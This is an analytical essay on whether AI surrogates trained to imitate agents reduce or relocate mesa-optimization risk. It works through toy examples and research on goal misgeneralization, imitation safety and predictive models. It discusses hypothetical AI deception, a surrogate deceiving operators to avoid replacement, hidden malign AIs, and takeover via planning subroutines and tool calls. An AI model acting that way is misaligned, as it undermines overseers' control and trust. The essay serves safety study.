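# Whether surrogate predictors of agents weaken or relocate mesa-optimization risk

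## What a surrogate predictor is and three ways it can work inside

A surrogate predictor (or surrogate) is a machine-learning model trained to predict what some agent, called the target agent, would do. The target agent may be a person, a computer program or another model. Training selects for matching the target agent's behaviour, regardless of how the surrogate does it. For example, a surrogate of a chess player may or may not calculate moves ahead, and a surrogate of a shopper may or may not contain anything like the shopper's preferences. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) draws a parallel with AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence without modelling the physical process of folding.

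AI safety researchers care about what happens inside a surrogate because of a hazard called mesa-optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters for ones that do well on a quantity the developers chose, called the base objective. The resulting network is often a collection of tuned rules, but it may also run a search of its own, which would make it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as *meta* is for "above"). The criterion it uses to choose among options is its mesa-objective. This is whatever criterion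 happened to produce good scores in training, not one a programmer wrote down. In new circumstances, the mesa-objective and the base objective can favor different choices, and the system may then competently pursue something its developers never chose.

On this definition, a system's behaviour does not determine whether it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search itself; its human designer did the searching. Two surrogates could therefore make identical predictions while only one is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent aim.

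### What the prediction loss measures

The usual way to build a surrogate is imitation learning, which records the situations an agent faced and the actions it took, then trains a model to give those actions high probability. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the target agent takes action a in situation s, and q(a|s) the probability that the surrogate assigns to it. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, minimises the average loss −log q(a|s) over the recorded pairs, as *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) sets out. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.105 nats for an action to which the surrogate gave probability 0.9, and 2.303 nats for one to which it gave 0.1.

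This loss splits into two parts. For any single action,

−log q(a|s) = −log p(a|s) + log [p(a|s) / q(a|s)].

Average both sides over the situations in the data and over the actions the agent takes in them, and the result is

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the target agent, the unpredictability left in its behaviour for someone who knows p exactly. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the agent's, and it is zero only where the two agree. Training can change q but not p, so lowering the loss is equivalent to lowering the divergence. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) states this equivalence for robot-style controllers.

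The entropy term is the lowest loss a predictor can reach, and nobody knows its value for large language models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports this kind of loss for successive models on the company's main evaluation dataset: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent ones. He does not expect a loss of zero to be possible, and he writes that the inherent entropy of the data is unknown. We therefore can't tell how much of a loss of 0.76 is error and how much is irreducible noise.

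Even a surrogate with the lowest possible loss is underdetermined in two respects. First, the loss averages over situations in the data, so predictions in situations that never occur there don't affect it. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) makes the same point about behavioural cloning, which has no information about the expert's action in states the expert did not visit. Second, the loss depends only on the output q(a|s), so every internal process that yields the same probabilities gets the same loss. The network's size, its architecture and the biases of the training algorithm all affect which process training finds, but they are not part of the loss.

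### A coin in a corridor

An invented example shows both gaps. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. At each step it moves towards the coin with probability 0.9 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.1. It can also pull objects, but the recorded corridors contain none and it never tries. The coin is at the right end in every recorded run.

The agent's entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats per step, and no surrogate can have a lower average loss. A surrogate that gave left and right equal chances would average 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 is divergence. A surrogate that predicted "right" with certainty would have an infinite loss the first time the agent slipped, so a good surrogate has to reproduce the slips as well as the direction.

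Here are three surrogates that all reach 0.325:

- The **heuristic surrogate** has learned a rule: right 90% of the time, left 10%. It represents neither a coin nor a goal, and it does no searching.
- The **faithful simulator** works as the agent does. It locates the coin, picks the step that brings the coin nearer, and one time in ten takes the opposite step.
- The **planning surrogate** represents the right end of the corridor as the agent's destination and searches for a route there. It gives the first move of that route probability 0.9 and the opposite move 0.1, because the records show slips at that rate.

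Comparing two moves in a bare corridor barely counts as "search", and the labels are useful only in richer settings. Still, the divergence is zero in all three cases, and it would stay zero after a million more runs with the coin on the right. Telling the cases apart requires testing in a different corridor or looking inside the network. Researchers have tried looking inside networks trained on chess.

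In a modified version of the corridor, the coin lies at the left end, and a closed door with a lever beside it blocks the way to the right. Each surrogate acts by drawing its moves from its own predictions. The target agent would turn left and fetch the coin.

The heuristic surrogate walks right until it meets the door and pushes against it, stepping back now and then and returning to push again. The faithful simulator turns left and, slips aside, goes to the coin. The planning surrogate walks right, pulls the lever, passes through the door and arrives at the right end, where there is nothing the agent was after. (The example grants it one piece of knowledge that the recorded runs could not supply, namely what levers do. A network with earlier training on human text might well have it.)

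Even here, the prediction loss poorly distinguishes the heuristic surrogate from the planning surrogate. On the walk to the door, both give probability 0.1 to the leftward step that the agent would take 90% of the time, and both score 2.08 nats per step. They behave differently at the obstacle, where the heuristic surrogate gets stuck and the planning surrogate gets past.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls getting stuck a failure of capability generalization, and calls competently reaching the wrong place goal misgeneralization. Its best-known experiment is a more elaborate version of the corridor, set in the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which in training was always at the right end, beside a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to random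 places, the agent generally ignored it and competently reached the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

CoinRun is evidence that trained networks do resolve this kind of ambiguity the wrong way. It is weaker evidence about surrogates, because its agents had no target agent to imitate. They learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward (here 10 points for the coin). CoinRun also doesn't show that the agent was planning. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed when it is more probable under a range of reward-seeking agents than under a range of fixed policies. This test covers only behaviour, so a network could pass it by following well-tuned rules for jumping and running, without the kind of search Hubinger and colleagues describe.

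### The question the three surrogates pose

Suppose developers train a surrogate on an agent far more capable than a coin collector. If the result resembles the heuristic surrogate, prediction has weakened the risk because the model has no aim to pursue. Outside its training data, it mostly fails by repeating actions that don't work. These failures can still do damage, but the model doesn't search for ways around obstacles.

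If the surrogate resembles the faithful simulator, it contains the agent's own search and the agent's goal. How dangerous that is depends on which agent the developers chose to imitate. The usual terms fit this case a little awkwardly, because the base objective is accurate prediction and the mesa-objective is the coin, so the two differ even when every prediction is perfect. For a surrogate, it is more useful to compare the mesa-objective with the target agent's goal.

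A planning surrogate moves the risk to a new aim, which is neither the agent's nor the developers' and fits the record of the agent's behaviour only because that record was ambiguous. A variant would plan towards accurate prediction, choosing whatever internal steps best forecast the agent, and would look like the other surrogates in the training corridor. A real network could also combine these mechanisms, for example by using rules in familiar situations and falling back on search in strange ones.

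### Where surrogates are in use

The largest surrogates are language models that have only been through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of mostly human writing. Their target agents are all the people and fictional characters whose words and actions appear in that writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the result as a predictor that can simulate many characters, or personas. For example, they gave an early-stage Claude model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference, which they argue requires modeling what both characters believe and want.

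Views about what lies beneath the characters an AI plays roughly match the three kinds of surrogate. Marks and colleagues mention the view that AI assistants are shallow pattern-matchers, which corresponds to the heuristic surrogate. In what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the simulated character, much as with a faithful simulator. At the opposite extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network has its own aims and plays the character only as long as that serves them. This goes further than the planning surrogate, whose aim is a mistaken reading of someone else's, but in both cases knowing the character would not be enough to predict what the system does. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which builds Claude, and say they are unsure how fully the characters explain an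 AI assistant's behavior.

In distillation, the target agent is a teacher model whose outputs a student network learns to reproduce. If the teacher's probabilities are available, p and the entropy floor are both known exactly, whereas the entropy floor for human text is unknown. Distillation matters commercially, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* warns that people use the word for very different things. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation is only one of several ways they follow.

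A third group of surrogates is built to imitate people. Centaur, the best known, is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further trained on records of human choices in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), it predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than cognitive models built for the particular tasks did. Newer systems draw on social surveys (Socrates) and social media (HumanLLM). Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is easier than generating a whole run of choices from scratch. On the harder task, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* found that Centaur's behaviour diverged systematically from that of humans. The corridor test was also of the harder kind, because each surrogate had to continue from the results of its own moves.

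The most capable models on the market are not pure surrogates. After pretraining, they go through reinforcement learning, which teaches them, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The base objective at that stage is reward rather than accuracy about a target agent. Training on reward can produce skilled pursuit of goals without an agent to imitate. Marks and colleagues cite networks that began from random parameters and reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games. If a deployed assistant does contain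 a search with its own objective, either stage of training could have produced it.

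## The case that surrogates weaken the risk

People give three reasons why surrogates might weaken the risk in the first of those stages, training on prediction alone. A surrogate may consist of learned rules with no goal behind them. If it copies humans well, it shouldn't take over the world, because they don't. And it may copy what an agent can do at one moment without copying how the agent keeps learning.

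### Rules without a goal

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between training that tunes rules for good actions in advance and a trained network that searches for good actions when it runs. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a short set of rules plays it perfectly. A lookup table that learns a separate output for each input can never be a mesa-optimizer. When developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, they expect the result to be mostly a network of tuned heuristics.

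An invented example shows what such a network lacks. A courier drives across a bridge every day to get from a depot to a hospital. A surrogate learns the trip as a table: at the depot, turn left; at the roundabout, take the second exit; at the bridge, drive on. One morning a barrier blocks the bridge.

A planner would represent the hospital as its destination and have a map showing where each road leads. The barrier changes the map, but the goal and the search procedure can stay the same. When the planner scores the routes again, the bridge route no longer reaches the hospital, and the tunnel route scores highest.

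The table lists the turns that used to lead to the hospital but not the hospital itself, so it contains no outcome to score. At the barrier, it applies whichever entry fits best, probably "drive on". It can't rank the tunnel above going home, because it contains no information about the purpose of crossing the bridge. Training could add an entry for a blocked bridge if the records included one, but the number of entries needed grows quickly. Ten roads that can each be open or blocked give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a planner handles all of them with one map and one procedure.

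Rules look safe because they can't search for ways around an obstacle. People fear a system that works around obstacles, including the people trying to stop it, and finding workarounds requires search. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power help with almost any goal, so capable goal-directed systems tend to acquire both as subgoals. A table of rules has no goal that staying switched on would serve, so it can't derive self-preservation as a subgoal.

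How far this applies to real surrogates depends on how varied their task is. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. There are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a search worth x bits costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the remainder evenly. Each situation then gets

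(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose training has P bits of optimization to divide among N kinds of situation. Without search, each kind gets P/N bits of tuning. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses f(x) of the P bits, so search is better when N is greater than f(x)/x. If a 20-bit search takes 500 bits to build, the break-even point is 25 kinds of situation. With ten kinds, using those 500 bits for tuning instead would give each kind 50 bits, so tuned rules are better. With a thousand kinds, it would give each only half a bit, so search is much better.

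Hubinger and colleagues call the model's assumptions questionable, but the dependence on N seems right, and it weakens the argument where the stakes are highest. A surrogate of one courier has a small N, but a language model has a large one because it has to predict people writing about nearly everything. Among other pressures, a penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance, while a penalty on program length favours search. For one long maze, a general maze-solver may be a shorter program than the list of turns, so search could arise even from training on a single maze.

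Real networks may also fit neither description neatly. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each output. An algorithm that repeats one step many times would need a copy of that step in many layers, which is an inefficient use of the network. Some alignment researchers therefore expect a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts. They compare it to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates very little in that second and relies on instincts built over years of calculation. If they are right, models will gradually get better at planning around obstacles as they improve, and there may be no clear point at which a surrogate becomes a mesa-optimizer. The limit on layers also applies only to a single output, so a model that writes out its reasoning can plan over thousands of outputs.

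Rules can also do harm without any goal. A surrogate of a nervous trader might learn to sell whenever prices fall, and ten thousand copies of it could turn a dip into a crash that none of them represents as an outcome. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to predict human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. A rule like "when someone threatens to replace you, deny and delay" would be enough to make a surrogate deceive its operators. But the surrogate could not use that rule to find a new way of resisting once the operators had blocked the old one, so the harm is easier to contain than harm from a surrogate that pursues a goal, provided somebody notices it.

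### Humans as a safe target

Cohen and Hutter's main argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) doesn't require the surrogate to be simple. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced one should get close. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it probably won't cause extinction, and that anyone who predicts it will must defend every step of their account of how it would. The rest of the paper responds to six such accounts, including one in which a planning subroutine takes over the imitator.

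If the argument works, an imitator becomes safer as it gets better at learning, because it imitates more accurately. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without putting the same burden on imitators.

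The conclusion covers little besides extinction. Humans lie, steal and start wars, and a good imitator of humans could do all three. The argument also needs the target agent to be human. A student network may learn from a teacher that reinforcement learning has already shaped, and we can't infer what that teacher would do from the fact that no human has seized the world. If the target is a malicious human, half of the argument still applies, because no malicious human has taken control of humanity either. The other half, that "very few would accept extinction", offers little reassurance about a target who wants mass death.

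Even for ordinary people, we can't tell from history whether they were unwilling to take over the world or just unable to. A surrogate that runs as a million fast copies might be able to, and there is no record of what humans do in that position. Defenders reply that most people stop taking large risks for more wealth once they are rich, that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would hold each other in check. The first two replies are about motives, but the third depends on limited power and would fail if one imitator became much more powerful than the rest. I think the extinction half of the argument holds up better, since a ruler who let humanity die out would lose their own family and friends.

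At one point, Cohen and Hutter themselves rely on human inability rather than goodwill. In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence and plays the part. Cohen and Hutter have a good answer, which is that a human author can describe such a character's strategy only in outline. No human could write text that would actually take over the world, so a model imitating a human author wouldn't write it.

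The argument also needs the surrogate to be accurate about rare, catastrophic actions. A takeover would be an obvious failure of imitation once it had happened, but training measures average loss, which a small chance of doing something no human would do barely changes. Suppose the target agent never takes a certain kind of action and the surrogate gives it probability ε. The divergence from the previous section is then at least −ln(1 − ε), which is roughly ε nats for small ε. A surrogate with a divergence of 0.001 nats could therefore give such actions a probability of up to about 0.1% at every step. At that rate, the probability of taking at least one of them over 1,000 independent decisions would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

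Most such errors would be harmless nonsense, and taking control of humanity would require many that fit together. If it took ten particular actions, each with a 0.1% chance, and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10⁻³⁰. Cohen and Hutter's main argument therefore covers random errors, but not errors with a common cause, such as a process inside the surrogate that steers many actions the same way. Whether prediction can produce such a process is the original question about mesa-optimization, and they need the six rebuttals because their main argument doesn't settle it.

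Bengio and colleagues build a formal safety argument around the same asymmetry. They propose a predictor that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. Its training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and never rewards a prediction for its consequences. To be dangerous, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They assume that few of the predictors that training could produce do this, and argue that nothing in training directly favors those few. From these premises and some assumptions about how training behaves, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

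Ordinary imitation of recorded behaviour also leaves consequences out of the loss, but Bengio and colleagues don't offer the same reassurance about it. They think a model that imitates what humans write will plausibly imitate human drives, because a drive is a common cause of many actions and copying it helps the model fit the data. They propose converting most text into records of the form "someone claimed x", so that the predictor treats an expressed desire as a fact about the speaker. They state what this conversion must achieve but don't yet have an algorithm for it. If they are right about drives, accurate imitation of humans is less safe than Cohen and Hutter suggest, and making the imitation more accurate won't fix the problem.

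### A snapshot of a learner

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) accepts that imitators resemble the people they imitate, who are mostly decent. He sees two ways for an AI to accomplish impressive things. It can search for actions that produce the outcomes it aims at, which he calls consequentialism and expects to be ruthless by default, or it can do what a skilled human would do. But he thinks an AI can't get far beyond its human training data by imitation.

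His reason concerns continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. Byrnes thinks such a model can imitate both "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the change from one to the other, at least not well enough to copy someone learning a subject missing from the training data.

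Byrnes has made the point in online discussions with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It searched through possible continuations before each move, consulting its network thousands of times, and used the results of its games to adjust the network's weights. In his thought experiment, AlphaZero trains until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, grandmaster level, and stops there. A transformer then trains on the full record of AlphaZero's climb from 0 to 2500. With its weights frozen, could the transformer continue the climb to 3500? (A lead of 1,000 Elo points means an expected score of about 99.7%.)

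Byrnes is confident that an imitation learner could easily copy the 2500-rated player but could not continue its improvement. Continuing it would require reproducing, with only temporary activations, what AlphaZero did through a very long series of weight changes that built on one another. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computation could do this. But he thinks the practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it, and a developer who does so is no longer doing imitation learning.

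One of several objections in the replies to Byrnes is that a language model can write notes and read them back, so that conclusions from its last layers return to its first. A model could write out a game search as text, listing positions with estimates of their value and revising the estimates as it goes. Byrnes answers with a second thought experiment, in which a model that has never encountered linear algebra gets a textbook on it as part of its prompt. He argues that the model would have to make sense of eigenvectors from scratch each time it produced a word, without having learned what a matrix is, and that its notes would only add more text it doesn't understand. His critics think training could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, but neither side has run the experiment.

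Another objection is that Byrnes blames imitation for a weakness of transformers. A network with a large memory that it could rewrite might learn to update that memory the way the target agent updates its weights. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 steps of a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines, and reported that the network kept learning up to the 100th step. This task is much simpler than inventing a science, but the result suggests that the imitation objective itself is not the obstacle. Byrnes is unimpressed by published claims that imitation has taught networks how to learn. He wants an example of a network that discovers better strategies than its teacher showed it, in the teacher's own environment, and he hasn't found one.

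I think the most telling objection is that humans learn, so a good imitation of a human would learn too. It sets Byrnes's argument against Cohen and Hutter's. If surrogates can't copy learning, they stop being accurate imitations of people over months or years, and their safety depended on that accuracy. If they can copy it, their abilities are no longer limited.

Current assistants are not pure surrogates, so they don't settle the question. Byrnes thinks they still get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, but Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is evidence against this.

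Byrnes concludes that developers who want an AI that keeps learning will have to add a learning loop, which has its own objective. The safety case for imitation doesn't cover what the loop adds. In his example, a Pac-Man player starts out imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, but it soon stops being kind if it keeps improving by reinforcement learning on the game score.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result formally. Hutter is also a co-author, so two defenders of pure imitation helped write this warning about what developers build on it. Developers often restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from a model that only predicts. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal version of that model, a Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about a trusted human and favours those that can be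 written as short programs.

Any such hypothesis has a rival that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts whatever earns the most reward. No past data can separate the two. If the rival's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. If Δ is 20 bits, a low figure chosen for illustration, that minimum is about one millionth.

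A pure imitator would hardly ever act on the rival, but a reward-seeking agent can adopt it for a total penalty of about 20 bits over its lifetime, even if the human would never behave that way. More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, using reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty. The base model did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems were still too weak to show the full failure.

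The surrogate might avoid this problem if its learning loop also imitates humans, so that it learns new things as a human would and for human reasons. Byrnes doubts this. He argues that something has to decide which new ideas to keep, and that over long periods only testing them by results can do that without letting errors accumulate, so the influence of the human data fades. A commenter replies that people also test ideas by results, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless about it. An imitator might copy both the testing and the instincts. Nobody has built a system that would show whether Byrnes or the commenter is right.

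### Whether incapacity counts as safety

Much of the reassurance above comes from a surrogate's inability to re-plan, write a takeover plan that works, or learn on the job. Byrnes jokes about this kind of safety, saying that a dirt clod is not a ruthless sociopath because it isn't intelligent at all.

For a particular model with frozen weights, I think incapacity does weaken the risk. The courier's table can't plan an escape, and we can be sure of that without knowing anything about its motives. But incapacity is reassuring only if someone has measured the limit and it stays in place. A user may remove it by giving the model a memory, a planning program or another round of training. Developers also have a strong incentive to remove it, since the limits that make a surrogate harmless also make it less useful. Byrnes estimates the market for AIs that can invent whole new fields, as humanity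 has, at a quadrillion dollars.

It is harder to show that a surrogate would be safer than a reward-trained system of equal ability. The argument from rules does little to show this, because a surrogate with equal ability in new situations would probably need some search. Byrnes doesn't expect a pure imitator to reach that level of ability. Cohen and Hutter's answer is that a capable imitator would hold back where humans would. Rules could reproduce human restraint in familiar situations, but a surrogate would probably have to reproduce the way humans decide, including what they want, to show the same restraint in a position of power that no human has occupied.

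## The case that a faithful simulator keeps the agent's optimizer

A large surrogate learns from agents with different and often conflicting goals, so to predict an action well it must first infer what sort of agent is acting.

Let g stand for an agent's hidden goal, and let π_g(a) be the probability that an agent with that goal takes action a in the present situation. The best available prediction is then

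P(a | context) = Σ_g P(g | context) · π_g(a).

The context is the surrogate's entire input, such as a prompt or a log of earlier actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of sum in *Shaking the foundations*, with a hidden variable for an expert's task or intentions. They point out that sampling an action from it is equivalent to first sampling a goal and then acting as an expert with that goal would. A surrogate that acts on samples from its predictions therefore acts like one of the agents in its data, not like their average.

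If those agents plan, an accurate π_g gives the results of planning towards g. The argument is that a surrogate can't get those results right in unfamiliar situations without planning itself. On this view, the network contains planning for every goal in the data, and the context selects the goal.

### One embezzler in a hundred

Suppose a surrogate trains on the records of 1,000 bookkeepers, ten of whom embezzle. Without any context, the probability that it is predicting an embezzler is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A user then gives it a ledger with regular payments to a company registered at the bookkeeper's home address. Suppose an embezzler is 200 times as likely as an honest bookkeeper to produce such a ledger. The odds become 200 to 99, and the probability rises to 200/299, or about 67%.

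Suppose also that an embezzler would disguise the next payment with probability 0.9 and an honest bookkeeper with probability 0.001. Without the ledger, the surrogate assigns a disguised payment a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%. With the ledger, it assigns 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.001, or about 60%. The network's weights are the same in both cases, so the network already had whatever it needed to disguise a payment before it was given the ledger.

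Subtle evidence can be enough. Five details that are each three times as likely if there is embezzlement, and are otherwise independent, together raise the odds of embezzlement by a factor of 243. A user could supply them without noticing. Removing embezzlers from the data helps, but a strong enough prompt can offset their removal. With one embezzler in 1,000, the same ledger gives a 17% probability of embezzlement, and a ledger ten times as incriminating brings it back to 67%.

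Real networks do make inferences of this kind. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on 10,000 invented encyclopedia articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both. The articles did not state the author's type, but a simple classifier could read it from the network's internal state at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote as that type 89% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a network can compute P(g | context), but these authors had beliefs without goals and did no planning, so it provides no evidence about the computation inside π_g.

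In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of agents in the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They asked the models how an AI assistant would act when misbehaving had obvious advantages. The model without added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training data, cut this to 9%, while adding as many about misaligned AIs raised it to 51%. The reduction also appeared on questions that had no matching documents (from 40% to 6%), but the increase did not. The mix of agents clearly matters, though its effect is not proportional to the number of documents. The documents about misaligned AIs may have had less effect because ordinary web text already describes plenty of such AIs.

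### Whether the planning is there

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to testing π_g itself. It trains a transformer to predict the best action in an unfamiliar task, given a record of earlier interactions with that task. According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the trained network forms a probability distribution over tasks, samples a task from it, and follows the best policy for that task. This is the goal-mixture formula with ideal agents in place of human ones.

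However, the equivalence concerns only the network's outputs. The 2023 paper describes the network as bypassing the sampling procedure, so it might map the record directly to an action. The formula also works with agents that don't plan. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a system called ROTE uses a language model to write short Python programs that might explain an agent's behaviour. It weights each program by how well it fits the agent's actions so far and combines the predictions of the most likely ones. Earlier methods assumed the agent was a planner and inferred its goal, but ROTE's programs can be simple scripts of habits.

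The formula is therefore compatible with a heuristic surrogate. But varied situations make planning more likely, as they did for the courier, and here the goals vary too. A planner that takes the goal as an input can serve for every agent in the data, so I think one shared planner is more likely than a separate one for each goal. A shared planner makes the problem worse, because anything that can give it a goal can use it.

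### Which agent the model predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a powerful language model that only predicts. The paper treats a prompt as an observation. The model infers which states of the world would probably have produced it, then predicts what comes next. The paper proposes using such a model to predict people doing valuable work, such as AI safety research.

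Their main worry is that the model will predict somebody else. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of an exceptional human player. By 2022, it was evidence of a machine. In the same way, a prompt that calls for better work than people normally produce raises the probability that an AI wrote it, and that AI may be malign. Hubinger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI and then complete a line naming the author. The completion was "an AI writer". When they put the line before the essay, the completion was "Sophia". (GPT-3.5 had been through further training, which may have biased it towards the first answer.)

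They argue that no prompt can remove this danger entirely. Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% probability to there being a hidden, malign AI that can and would fake any document. If a user asks for a document that honest people would produce with probability 10%, the hidden AI accounts for about 1% of the prediction. If that probability is 0.01%, the hidden AI accounts for about 91%. (The figures are mine.) Prompts that describe a world with less AI, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, don't help once that world is less likely than the hidden AI, because the AI could have faked the news of the disaster too.

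A surrogate with only human ability would be a dangerous adviser if it did its best to act as a malign superintelligence, just as a human would. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting could safely elicit work up to the level of the best imaginable group of humans, but not beyond it.

Even so, Hubinger and colleagues think that predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, which is the problem of getting a model that really is the kind of predictor its developers want, not one that merely behaves like it in training. They argue that deception has an advantage when the intended goal is much more complicated than the simplest alternative, as "satisfy human preferences" is even for a model that understands the world well. "Predict the next word" is simple, so a model that has another goal and derives the right behaviour from it has little advantage.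 Training on prediction also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and it gives the model less reason to learn about its own situation than reinforcement learning does. They caution, however, that the model must also represent where its data come from, which could be complicated.

These two positions are consistent because a model can have accurate prediction as its only objective and still output an embezzler's next move. When the bookkeeper surrogate gives a disguised payment a probability of 60%, training has worked as intended, and a more accurate surrogate would copy the embezzler better. Hubinger and colleagues say that they are not discussing mesa-optimizers. But a faithful simulator of a planner contains a search with an objective, so it can be a mesa-optimizer under the definition Hubinger helped write in 2019 and still be well aligned in the 2023 sense.

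Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that keeps several plausible hypotheses about a trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If it can't rule out either the honest bookkeeper or the embezzler, it gives a disguised payment a probability of 0.001 (the honest bookkeeper's figure) and a proper one 0.1 (the embezzler's). The remaining 0.899 goes to asking for help. This is much safer than the mixture, provided the honest bookkeeper is among the hypotheses, but few firms would want a bookkeeper that asks for help 90% of the time. The imitator is also theoretical, and nobody knows how to get a large network to behave like it.

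### The rational-subroutine argument

A planner that exists only to help with prediction might still do something else. In a January 2023 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning. Cohen and Hutter call this the rational-subroutine argument and complete it with a second step, in which the subroutine discovers that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then gains it.

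Cohen and Hutter think the argument conflates two kinds of reasoning, and they make the same objection to Krueger's argument that imitators may learn optimal planning instead of human planning. People plan fairly well but a bit lazily, and a surrogate of people needs only that kind of planning. It doesn't seem to need a planner that would seize every available resource to ensure success.

Their more basic objection is that a planning subroutine returns a plan but doesn't carry it out. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account, the subroutine returns a list of keystrokes. No computers get made unless something enters those keystrokes, and nobody has argued that any part of the imitator would do so.

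Cohen and Hutter allow one exception. The subroutine's answer changes some values in the computer's memory, so if its list of actions consisted of writing to those same memory locations, returning the plan would also carry it out. But the surrogate uses the subroutine to imitate people, who don't plan by choosing values for the memory of the machine simulating them. Cohen and Hutter see no reason the surrogate would ever give the subroutine such inputs.

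I think this objection succeeds against Yudkowsky's argument as stated. The ability to plan doesn't imply a standing goal, any more than being able to find a route implies a wish to travel. But the objection depends on a gap between the plan and the world.

### When software carries out the predictions

Developers often close that gap on purpose. A model writes a command in an agreed format, called a tool call, and ordinary software sends the email or makes the payment. If a firm connects the bookkeeper surrogate to its bank this way, a few lines of code outside the network supply the step that Cohen and Hutter found missing.

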